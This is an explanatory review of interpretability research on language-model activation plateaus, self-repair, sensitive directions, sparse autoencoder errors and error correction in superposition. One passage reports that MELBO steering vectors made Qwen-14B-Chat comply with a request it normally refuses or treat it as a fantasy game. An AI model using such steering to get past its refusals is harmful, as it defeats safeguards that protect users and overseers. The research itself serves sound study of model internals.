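Part of the repair came from the final layer normalisation, which divides the activation by a scale S before the model computes its logits. If an ablation changes the scale to S′, and no other component reacts, the change in the correct token's logit L is

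ΔL = (S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)D,

where D is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose L = 15 and D = −0.5, and the ablation shortens the activation enough to make S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the loss disappears because of a 2% change in scale. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as rough. They warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting a network into a state that no text would produce.

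#### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Later work found a similar opposition in ordinary runs, with nothing ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

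One experiment scaled a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B by factors from 0 to 2 to test whether that contribution causes the next layer to oppose it. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly as the factor rose, and the relationship was nearly linear. But the experiment measured opposition with cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the opposing vector and not its length, so the result doesn't show how much of the contribution the next layer removes.

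Patrawala and colleagues analysed the layer's Jacobian along the fifty directions that contribute most to the earlier layer's output. When a small disturbance Δ lies along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the layer adds roughly λΔ, which leaves (1 + λ)Δ in the residual stream. The eigenvalues clustered around −1, which would cancel the disturbance, and around 0.5, which would strengthen it. Where neighbouring layers didn't oppose each other, most eigenvalues were close to 0.

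These eigenvalues come from a symmetrised Jacobian, the average of the Jacobian and its transpose. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore means only that the layer cancels the perturbation along its original direction. The layer may also write something orthogonal to the perturbation, and so pass on the information in another form.

Plateaus in general can't depend on this opposition. Patrawala and colleagues found it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in Phi or GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied plateaus most closely. Sharp jumps between prompts also occur in Phi, so they can occur without the opposition.

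#### The decay of injected vectors

If later layers counteract a disturbance, it should fade as it passes through the network. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers added concept vectors to the residual stream and compared the activations with those of an unaltered run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs' activations returned towards 1, and their difference along the injected vector shrank. The paper calls the decay exponential, though it gives no rate in its text, and attributes it to the network actively attenuating the disturbance.

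Neither measurement proves that the layers actively shrink the disturbance. Cosine similarity also rises if the layers add the same large vector to the original and perturbed activations. For example, a disturbance of length 6 at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.86. If the activation grows to length 30 and the disturbance stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.98. The second measurement shows that the disturbance fades along its original direction, but the disturbance could continue in other directions.

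Another experiment in the paper suggests that some effects of the injection persist in later layers. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. They then converted the activations of later layers directly into logits to see at which layer the right answer appeared. Accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the injection became easier to find at the position where the model answers, even as the injected direction faded.

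### Compression or compensation?

A plateau could come from compression, where the layers map similar activations to similar results, regardless of why the activations differ. It could also come from active compensation, where another part of the network uses information the perturbation left intact to replace a missing contribution.

Finding that a layer opposes a disturbance doesn't show which of the two is happening. Suppose two activations differ by δ when they enter a layer, and the vectors that the layer adds to them differ by ε. Afterwards the activations differ by δ + ε, whose squared length is

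|δ|² + 2δ·ε + |ε|².

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If two activations differ by δ before a layer, and the layer's outputs for them differ by ε, then they differ by δ + ε after it. The squared distance between them is now |δ|² + 2δ·ε + |ε|², which can be smaller than |δ|² only if δ·ε is negative. So any layer that brings two activations closer together must write something that partly opposes their difference, even if it does nothing we would call repair.

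Opposition from later layers produces a plateau with an edge only if the opposition has a limit. If the layers always removed 80% of a disturbance, the response would be a straight line with a fifth of the original slope. Suppose instead that they remove 80% but never more than 2.4 units. Disturbances of size 1, 3 and 5 then leave 0.2, 0.6 and 2.6, so the response rises slowly at first and then steeply. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's opposition began to weaken when they amplified a contribution much further, which is some evidence for a limit.

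Compression better explains the GPT-2 Large results. The two prompts are identical before the last token, and the experiments replaced the whole activation at that token. No information about whether the prompt ended in "big" or "in" remained elsewhere in the network, so no component could restore the original activation. An ablation, in contrast, replaces only one component's output, so later heads can still use the rest of the residual stream.

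Researchers could distinguish these explanations more directly by interpolating between prompts that also differ in their earlier words and running each intermediate activation in both prompts' contexts. If the output stayed longer with whichever prompt supplied the context, the earlier words would be helping to restore it. If the jump happened at the same place in both contexts, compression at the last position would be the better explanation.

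An experimenter could also freeze heads and MLPs one at a time, holding each at its value in the undisturbed run, and measure how much further the disturbance then moves the final activation. A large increase from one or two components would suggest compensation, like the response of attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla example. Compression of the kind in GPT-2 Large should give small increases from many MLPs. The experimenter would need to record the full L2 distance at each layer, because the relative distance d can fall when the two prompts' activations move apart, and the projection onto the original direction can shrink while the disturbance continues in another direction.

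## Which directions change the output at the smallest size?

The length of a plateau depends on the direction in which an activation moves. In GPT-2 small, smaller perturbations change the output along the difference between two natural activations than along directions drawn uniformly at random. Most of this gap disappears when the random directions have the same covariance as natural activations. Whether a direction counts as sensitive therefore depends on what it is compared with, and sometimes also on the size of the perturbation and how the output is measured.

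### Directions towards another natural activation

In the 2024 experiments where they found plateaus in GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel moved a natural activation either towards another natural activation, from unrelated text, or towards a random one with matching mean and covariance. The KL divergence rose at a smaller distance when the target was natural, and also at a smaller angle when they rotated the activation at constant norm.

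They had predicted this from the idea that features are directions. If so, the difference between two natural activations is a sum of a couple of hundred feature directions, whereas a random vector spreads its length over far more. A step towards another natural activation therefore changes each affected feature by more than a random step of the same length, so they expected it to change the output at a smaller size.

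They placed the plateau edge where the KL divergence exceeds 0.5. This threshold separated the two groups reasonably well, though less clearly than expected from the curves. They also blended a natural target with two random ones in varying proportions, and the pure natural target had the earliest edge. This is weak evidence that natural directions are special, because the blends varied along only two of the 768 dimensions.

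In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in the direction results. His work with Daniel Lee had shown that much of the difference might come from how he had constructed the directions.

### The dispute about SAE errors

Lee and Heimersheim re-examined a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE never reproduces an activation x exactly, so replacing x with its reconstruction moves it by an error vector, SAE(x) − x. Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had compared this replacement with random steps of the same length in GPT-2 small. The SAE errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random steps, depending on the layer. Changing only the norm of x to that of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so the extra divergence came from the direction of the error. This looked like a defect in SAEs, since their errors seemed to point in directions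 that the model was unusually sensitive to.

However, Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Natural activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions in which they hardly vary may have little effect on the network's output. Suppose only 100 of the 768 dimensions affect the output. An isotropic vector has on average 13% of its squared length in those dimensions, so a random step of length 20 moves the activation only about 7 units within them. An SAE is trained on natural activations, so its errors could lie mostly in the dimensions that affect the output, a possibility Gurnee himself had raised.

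#### A baseline with realistic covariance

Lee and Heimersheim constructed a fairer random direction as follows:

1. Draw two random activations, r₁ and r₂, with the mean and covariance Σ of natural activations at the chosen layer.
2. Subtract one from the other. The means cancel, and the difference has covariance 2Σ, so it varies most where natural activations vary most.
3. Divide by the length to get a unit direction, d = (r₁ − r₂)/|r₁ − r₂|.

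They call this a "cov-random mixture". Heimersheim and Mendel had instead used the direction r − x, from the original activation to a single random one. Moving a fraction t of the way to r gives

x + t(r − x) = (1 − t)x + tr,

so a quarter of the way along, only three quarters of x remains. This direction weakens everything in the original activation while adding something new. An SAE direction need not subtract x, so r − x is an unfair baseline for it.

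Lee and Heimersheim compared the average KL divergence for five kinds of direction at layer 6. In the table, n stands for a natural activation from other text:

| Direction | Contains −x? | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | No | Much smaller than r₁ − r₂ |
| r₁ − r₂ (random mixture) | No | Almost the same as n₁ − n₂ |
| n₁ − n₂ (natural mixture) | No | Almost the same as r₁ − r₂ |
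| r − x (towards a random activation) | Yes | Larger than r₁ − r₂ |
| n − x (towards a natural activation) | Yes | Larger than n₁ − n₂ and r − x |

Natural directions had a clear advantage only when the direction contained −x. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting x had probably influenced the earlier result.

Geometry may explain part of the effect of subtracting x. Suppose r is as long as x and at right angles to it. A step towards r, along r − x, turns the activation by 67.5° if the step is as long as x, while a step of the same length at right angles to x turns it by only 45°. When the steps are a fifth as long as x, the angles are 9.4° and 11.3°, so subtracting x increases the rotation only if the step is long enough.

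Subtracting x doesn't fully explain the original result, because both of the directions that Heimersheim and Mendel compared contained −x. It also doesn't affect their rotation experiment, in which natural targets still changed the output at smaller angles. Rotation uses only the part of a direction at right angles to x, which is the same for r − x as for r.

Where the path ends may matter instead. A path to another natural activation ends where the network makes a different, definite prediction, whereas a path along n₁ − n₂ need not end near any natural activation. The layer could matter too, since Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed a much earlier one. In a longer forum version of the paper, Daniel Lee (2024) reports that when layer 2 was perturbed, including −x also raised the KL divergence but made little difference to the L2 distance at layer 11.

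#### Are SAE errors still abnormal?

The excess Gurnee found mostly disappeared with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors changed the output far more than isotropic vectors of equal length, but the random mixture changed it about as much as the errors did. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsity. At other layers, the errors sometimes had a larger effect than the mixture and sometimes a smaller one, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

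On average, then, SAE errors affect the output about as much as a realistic random vector does. An ideal SAE would leave out only what the model doesn't use, so its errors would affect the output less. Although their average effect is ordinary, the errors are still partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

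### SAE type and sparsity

Lee and Heimersheim also compared three types of SAE. A local SAE learns to reproduce the activation. An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output, so its reconstruction may lie far from the original activation. The third type learns to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers. Lee and Heimersheim measured sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

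They first extended the reconstruction errors beyond their actual length. For local SAEs, the response curves stayed close to the random mixture, and errors from sparser SAEs had a larger effect. For both types of end-to-end SAE, the curves stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. This low start is expected, because these SAEs are trained to make errors that barely change the predictions.

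In the end-to-end types, the order of the SAEs' effects by sparsity reversed between perturbation lengths below 50 and above 70. The paper describes the same order for both ranges, so it is unclear which SAEs had the larger effect at which size. For the plain end-to-end type, the reversal disappeared when the experimenters measured the L2 distance at layer 11. Lee suspects that the reversal comes from training these SAEs to minimise KL divergence.

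The experimenters chose SAE latents that were inactive in the current text and added their directions to the activation. For all three types of SAE, these directions had larger effects than the isotropic baseline, but whether they also had larger effects than the random mixture depended on the SAE's type and sparsity. Within each type, latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects.

At an L0 of around 30, the plain end-to-end latents had the smallest effect. Local latents had a larger effect than the third type at short lengths, but the gap narrowed as the length increased. This surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who had expected training on the output to find the directions that affect it most. They suggest that end-to-end latents are closer to isotropic, so more of their length lies in directions along which natural activations hardly vary.

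Lee notes that the latents of sparser SAEs may also have a larger effect simply because they align better with the directions in which activations vary most. If so, the larger effect doesn't show that they match the model's features more closely. Comparing SAE types at equal L0 (the number of active latents) may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

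### Removing a latent or doubling it

The output can be much more sensitive to moving the activations one way along a direction than the opposite way. Jack Lindsey tested this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using a sparse autoencoder on the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On text where a latent was active, he multiplied the latent's activation by 0 or 2 and measured the average increase in the model's loss (the negative log probability of the correct next token).

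If the latent has strength f and unit direction d, removing it gives x − fd and doubling it gives x + fd. The two steps have equal length and opposite directions. Lee and Heimersheim report that removal had a much larger effect than doubling. They connect this with their own finding about −x, since both experiments suggest that removing what is already in an activation has a larger effect than adding to it.

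The loss can create the asymmetry even if the network responds linearly. Suppose the correct token leads its only rival by 2 logits, and a latent contributes 1 of them. Removing the latent raises the loss by 0.19, while doubling it lowers the loss by 0.08, even though the lead changes by 1 logit each time. Measuring the L2 distance at a later layer would show whether the layers themselves respond unequally.

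Lindsey also compared the latents with other perturbations of the same size and concluded that SAE directions affect the output unusually strongly. He described the results as preliminary.

### Sensitivity to very small steps

The experiments so far used finite steps. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-2 is also more sensitive to infinitesimal steps along natural differences. They measured sensitivity by the absolute directional derivative of the loss, |∇L · d|, which is how fast the loss L begins to change as an activation moves in direction d. Unlike KL divergence, loss generally has a nonzero slope at the starting point.

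From layer 3 onwards, the derivatives were larger along differences between natural activations than along random directions, including random directions with matched covariance. This seems to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim, who found almost no difference between natural and random mixtures at layer 6. The results may differ because loss depends only on the correct token's probability, while KL divergence depends on the whole distribution. The difference between natural and random directions could also exist at infinitesimal size and fade as the step grows. Measuring both loss and KL divergence along the same directions, from very small steps upwards, would show which explanation is right.

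Olmo and colleagues also found that changing a perturbation's direction can change its effect on loss by up to three orders of magnitude. The extreme ratio needs some caution because loss can rise or fall, so it barely changes along a direction at right angles to the gradient. Dividing by such a small change can give almost any ratio.

Gradients did help to find directions with large effects at finite size. One modified SAE chose its active latents partly by gradient. Steering with its latents raised the probability of their associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as steering with those of a comparable ordinary SAE. Most of the gain came from having fewer latents with little effect, since the strongest latents had similar effects in both SAEs.

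### Turning an activation or changing its length

The advantage of one kind of perturbation over another can shrink greatly with size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared rotations with changes of length in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. For an activation h and a chosen distance δ, they either multiplied h by 1 ± δ/|h| or rotated it in a random direction by the angle that also moves it exactly δ. The norms were typically between 15 and 25. For a norm of 20, a distance of 1 means a change in length of 5% or a rotation of 2.9°, and a distance of 10 means a change of 50% or a rotation of 29°. They applied the changes at every token position in eight middle layers and measured the increase in loss, from a baseline of 4.1:

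| Distance δ | Increase from changing length | Increase from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The ratio of damage from rotation to damage from changing length drops from 43 to 5 before the damage from rotation reaches half of its maximum. Over that range, the damage from changing length grows about 78-fold and the damage from rotation about 10-fold, so much of the early drop comes from the flat start of the length curve. Vardhan and Teja attribute the falling ratio to saturation, because a rotation of size 10 already damages the model almost as much as one of size 20, but the damage from rotation levels off only after the early drop.

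Rotation does more damage than a change of length at every size in the table, but the order reverses on a test of whether the model assigns a higher probability to "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs". On that test, changes of length at δ = 5 lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, and rotations lowered it by only 1.6. The same rotations nearly doubled the loss on ordinary text.

The experimenters' rotations and rescalings move the activations the same distance only at the point of intervention. They perturbed eight layers in succession, and at δ = 5 the rotated activations were 35.9 from their original values by the last of these layers, while the rescaled ones were 12.7 away. The ratios therefore describe the combined effect of repeated perturbations rather than the edge of the plateau for a single perturbation.

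At δ = 2, rotation also did 57 times as much damage to loss as changing the length in Pythia-1.4B, and 33 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changing the length did about five times as much damage as rotation when the perturbation was small. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that rescales the activation without subtracting its mean. This is a guess based on one model, and since both kinds of normalisation remove differences in length, it isn't obvious why switching between them would reverse the result.

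### Searching for sensitive directions at a chosen size

An experimenter can also search for sensitive directions instead of choosing them in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method for this, known as MELBO. It adds a vector v to an early layer and adjusts v to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, while keeping its length fixed at a radius R. For a single prompt, a simple version of the problem is to maximise

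Σ |zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)|², subject to |v| = R,

where zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t with v added, and the sum runs over the tokens. The search starts from a random vector and climbs the gradient, recomputing it at each step. Different starting vectors can lead to different solutions, and the experimenter can force each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The method needs no examples of the behaviour it might find.

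In one test, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only made the model reword its refusal, but a few made it comply or treat the request as part of a fantasy game. Random vectors of the same length usually caused a rewording or no change. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors of any length did not produce meaningfully different text.

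High-dimensional geometry partly explains this. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.04 along any given direction. To move the activation equally far along that direction, a random vector would have to be about 28 times as long as a vector pointing along it, and at that length its other components might well ruin the output.

#### What changes with the radius

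When R is very small, the later activations change in proportion to v. The best direction is the one that their Jacobians together stretch most, and changing R only scales the effect. At larger radii, the responses become nonlinear, and a different direction can have the largest effect. Suppose the response is α along one direction and 3 · max(0, α − 2) along another. The second response is larger only when α is above 3, so a search at radius 1 would choose the first direction. A search at radius 4 would choose the second, even though its response has zero slope at α = 0.

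Mack and Turner usually found an intermediate range of the radius R in which the vectors produced fluent but different text. The vectors did little at smaller radii, and the text could become gibberish at larger ones. They suggest using a small radius and more computation to find the most important directions, since larger radii give more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* tested a range of radii on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scoring each by the average similarity between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). The score peaked at R = 0.7 and fell sharply on both sides, and the model produced nonsense at higher radii. According to the write-up, this score may not be a good guide to the best radius.

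Directions found from the slope at zero can work well at finite size. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand steered Qwen3-14B along the directions that the Jacobian between two layers stretches most. Across seven behavioural evaluations, these vectors performed almost as well as MELBO's by logit difference and modestly worse when a language model judged the generated text. In an earlier test on one prompt in the much smaller Qwen-1.8B, Mack found nothing interesting along the corresponding directions at any perturbation size. The similar scores don't show that the Jacobian method and MELBO find the same directions. Testing that would require comparing their vectors at several radii.

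## Do the thresholds reveal the features the network computes with?

In the language models tested so far, a perturbation along a single candidate feature starts to change the output at a slightly shorter length than one split between two. One theory of how networks compute in superposition predicts this, because it requires networks to suppress small disturbances spread over many features. However, a network without superposition could respond in the same way, so the thresholds don't yet reveal which features a network computes with.

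### The error-correction argument

The argument starts with overlapping directions. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions φₖ, each of length one and multiplied by its feature's strength fₖ. A later layer can estimate the strength of feature k by taking the dot product of the activation with φₖ, which gives

fₖ + Σ fⱼ (φⱼ · φₖ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. With more features than that, some must overlap, and the sum is the interference they cause. At an overlap of 0.04, which is typical of random directions in 768 dimensions, 25 features active at strength 1 typically cause an interference of about 0.2 on any other feature.

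Removing this interference generally takes a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features that share one dimension. If they point in opposite directions, the activation is f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, recovers f₁ whenever f₂ is inactive. As the features become rarer, this readout explains nearly all the variance of each feature, while no linear readout explains more than half.

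Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how a network could compute with such features as well as store them. Their features are either on (1) or off (0), and only a few are on at once. The network has to work out whether both features in each pair are on. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead checks whether at least two features in a random subset are on. The network then checks a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other active features add noise to each neuron, but averaging keeps the error small.

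Some error remains, and it can grow exponentially over many layers. If every layer doubled it, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which output the same features with much less interference. They prove that a network built this way can run deep computations on more features than it has dimensions, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

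Error correction of this kind leads to a plateau. For example, a correction step could map every feature value below 0.3 to 0 and every value above 0.7 to 1. A perturbation along one inactive feature then has no effect until its length reaches 0.3. If the perturbation is split equally between four inactive features at right angles, each receives half its length, so the threshold rises to 0.6. With 100 such features, each receives a tenth of the length, and the threshold is 3.

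Heimersheim and Mendel drew this conclusion in 2024. They assumed that a random perturbation spreads over many of about 20,000 features. If so, a step along a single feature should leave the plateau soonest, and mixing in even a little of another direction should delay the exit. Heimersheim tried to check the assumption by passing random directions through an SAE. Anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents became active, most often around 30, but he wasn't sure that this was a valid use of the SAE.

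The argument also depends on error correction being necessary, which is its least secure step. Hänni and colleagues prove that networks with correction layers can compute in superposition, but they leave open whether networks without those layers can do so too. Shi and colleagues describe a related result from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). For certain families of tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the results than a layer needs to store them. This limits how much a network can compute but doesn't determine how it must handle interference.

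The networks in Hänni and colleagues' proofs are also simpler than transformers, since they have no attention and their features are all binary and sparse. The paper describes the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence of error correction.

### Comparing single directions with mixtures

Whether a direction counts as sensitive depends heavily on the baseline, as the disputes over GPT-2 showed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced this problem by comparing two candidate features with mixtures of the two. If a network corrects errors in each feature separately, the plateau should end at a larger perturbation for the mixtures than for the individual features.

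Their main candidates were contrastive directions. Each is the average difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. They built 33 of these directions, 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They also tested the 33 most active latents of an SAE and a set of directions found by MELBO, which searches for directions with large effects on later layers.

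They made each pair of directions orthogonal to the activation and to each other, and combined them as

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂.

The angle φ sets the mixture, with d₁ alone at 0°, d₂ alone at 90° and equal parts at 45°. For each mixture, they rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and took the median response over 30 snippets of web text. Their plateau-breaking angle is the rotation angle α at which this median crosses a threshold.

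To summarise the angles, they assume that the response to a perturbation v depends on

w₁|d₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|d₂ · v|ᵖ,

where w₁ and w₂ describe how sensitive the network is to each direction. The plateau ends when this sum reaches a fixed level. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, the angle α for a mixture satisfies

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

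This is the equation of a superellipse. With each axis scaled by its own edge, the curve is a circle when p = 2, and only the total length of the perturbation matters. As p increases, the curve bulges towards a square, where each direction has its own threshold and the network responds only when the perturbation crosses one of them.

#### Why one threshold did not work

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim stopped using a single threshold for all directions because the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence. If the curves' peaks range from 1 to 70, for example, the weakest direction never reaches a threshold of 5, while the strongest crosses it at 7% of its peak. As a result, most of the superellipse fits were ill-defined.

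The threshold is set separately for each pair, at half the peak of the less responsive direction. This makes the fits possible, but it also means that plateau-breaking angles from different pairs can't be compared directly. The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive each direction is, because the equation divides by each direction's own edge. Two directions with weak effects can therefore have a high exponent, while two with strong effects have an exponent of 2.

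#### How large is the effect?

For two equally sensitive directions, setting φ = 45° in the equation shows that an equal mixture needs

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the length of either direction alone. Length here means the distance moved at right angles to the original activation, which is proportional to sin α. The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean exponents:

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Extra length for an equal mixture |
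|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The effect is small. If two contrastive directions each have their edge at 30°, their equal mixture has its edge at about 32°. With an exponent of 3, the mixture would have to be 12% longer than either direction alone to reach its edge, and with fully independent thresholds it would have to be 41% longer.

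The random differences are the most informative control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made them the same way as the contrastive directions, by averaging 30 differences between activations, but the texts in each pair had no concept in common. The random differences share the covariance of natural activations, which explained much of the apparent sensitivity in earlier experiments, but their exponent is close to 2. Covariance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result for contrastive directions.

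The evidence is weaker for MELBO, whose interval reaches down to 2.01 and overlaps the interval for the random differences. MELBO also searches for directions where the response peaks, so it may favour directions that beat their mixtures whether or not they are features.

The contrastive result held in all six models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held when the experimenters added vectors instead of rotating, perturbed later layers, used KL divergence, halved or doubled the threshold, or started from activations on code or Chinese text. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

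### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

When p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, a weighted sum of squares. A quadratic form in d dimensions has at most d principal axes, so at most d directions can stand out from all the others. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions and is especially sensitive to each of them, the exponent p must be greater than 2.

Suppose, for example, that three features lie in a plane along lines 60° apart, and the network is equally sensitive to all three. For a perturbation of length 1 in that plane, the squares of its components along the three lines add up to 1.5 whichever way it points. The network therefore responds equally in every direction in the plane, so the thresholds don't reveal which directions are the features.

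But an exponent above 2 doesn't guarantee that features stand out. With p = 3 in the same example, the sum is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two features, so the mixture is slightly more sensitive. With p = 6, the sums are 1.03 and 0.84, so the features stand out. The features in this example overlap much more than the theory assumes they do in a large network. A lower exponent could be enough there.

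A higher exponent also doesn't make every feature more sensitive than every mixture. Suppose three features at right angles have weights of 4, 4 and 1. At p = 2.4, an equal mixture of the two strong features gives a sum of about 3.5, compared with 1 for the weak feature alone. The exponent can therefore show that a direction is more sensitive than its mixtures with a particular partner, but it can't rank all directions by sensitivity.

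### A small network with known features

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a small two-layer network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. Its input is a list with one number per feature, two of them 1 and the rest 0, plus random noise. Its task is to output the list without the noise. Since it has only 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, it has to do this in superposition.

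Perturbations along pairs of true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, with the highest values in the network with the most features per neuron. When the experimenters rotated the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell towards 2, reaching 2.3–2.6 at a cosine similarity of 0.8. Rotating contrastive directions in Gemma-2-9B similarly lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

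Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the exponents measured in language models are probably too low, because contrastive directions only approximate the true features. That is possible, but the measurements fit equally well if the directions are accurate and the true exponent is about 2.4.

The small network shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not that training produces it, because the experimenters chose the weights at random and tuned only two numbers, which scale the input and the output. They also chose an activation function, tanh cubed, that is almost flat near zero and so suppresses small values. The network's features are at right angles at the input, where the perturbation enters, whereas features in a language model's residual stream would already overlap at the point of perturbation.

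Results from the 8,192-feature version also suggest that the exponent applies only to mixtures of a few features. Single features reached the threshold at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, and an equal mixture of two reached it at 4.70, about as expected from the fitted exponent of 2.91. A random direction, which spreads its length over all 8,192 features, reached the threshold at 5.93. That is only 1.4 times the length for a single feature, whereas the same power law would predict about 3.5 times.

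### Other explanations for the same result

In the forum version of their paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they can't directly show that language models compute in superposition. They argue that such computation would require feature-specific error correction, and that their results are evidence of this correction. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an exponent above 2 would be without error correction.

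#### Correct predictions and linear features

One reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's 2024 report expected plateaus in any model that predicts text well, and also offered a simple explanation of sensitive directions. If later layers read features along particular directions, a random perturbation barely changes any of these readings, while a step along one of the directions changes the corresponding reading a lot. Neither this explanation nor the argument for plateaus requires superposition.

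Linear readings alone would give an exponent of 2, because the squared L2 distance would be a quadratic form. Adding a threshold to each reading is enough to raise the exponent. Suppose a network has two features in two dimensions, and each contributes to the output only by the amount its reading exceeds 1. If the plateau ends when the L2 distance reaches 1, a perturbation along a single feature ends it at length 2, and an equal mixture of the two ends it at length 2.41. These lengths give an exponent of about 4.4, even though the features don't overlap and there is no interference to correct. The thresholds could instead help the network make yes-or-no decisions.

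The experiments also tested too few directions to answer this question. The argument against p = 2 matters only if a network is especially sensitive to more directions than it has dimensions. The experiments used 33 contrastive directions and 33 SAE latents in a model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, so each candidate could have its own dimension. They also excluded the 210 of 528 contrastive pairs whose directions overlapped most, because making those pairs orthogonal would distort them. This was reasonable, but the remaining pairs are the ones that should interfere with each other least.

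A stronger test would be to look for more than 3,584 distinct directions that all beat their mixtures. The SAE in this experiment has about 16,000 latents, which is enough candidates.

#### Learned robustness

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus might instead reflect learned robustness, with broad basins around natural activations. They note that candidate features would still differ from the controls, whatever causes the plateaus. That difference supports their claim that the network treats the candidate directions differently, but basins could produce it too.

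Many properties of text are discrete. For example, a passage is usually in French or in English, and its main character is usually male or female. Suppose natural activations form a cluster for each combination of two such properties, and later layers move every activation towards the nearest cluster. If neighbouring clusters are 10 apart, a step that changes one property reaches the boundary at a length of 5. A step that mixes both changes equally has to be 7.1 long, or 41% longer, to reach either boundary. This difference arises even though the network only moves whole activations towards clusters and never corrects an individual feature.

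Activations built from unusual combinations of features could help distinguish the two explanations. Feature-by-feature correction should work for any sparse combination, including ones that real text never produces, whereas learned basins might exist only around familiar combinations. Giglemiani and colleagues assembled activations from SAE directions and found that they had shorter plateaus than natural ones. This counts against the simplest form of error correction, although the SAE directions may not be the features that the network corrects.

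#### Returning to the surface of natural activations

Natural activations may also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. Later layers could then map a slightly displaced activation back to the surface without treating any fixed direction as a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider this explanation broadly consistent with their results.

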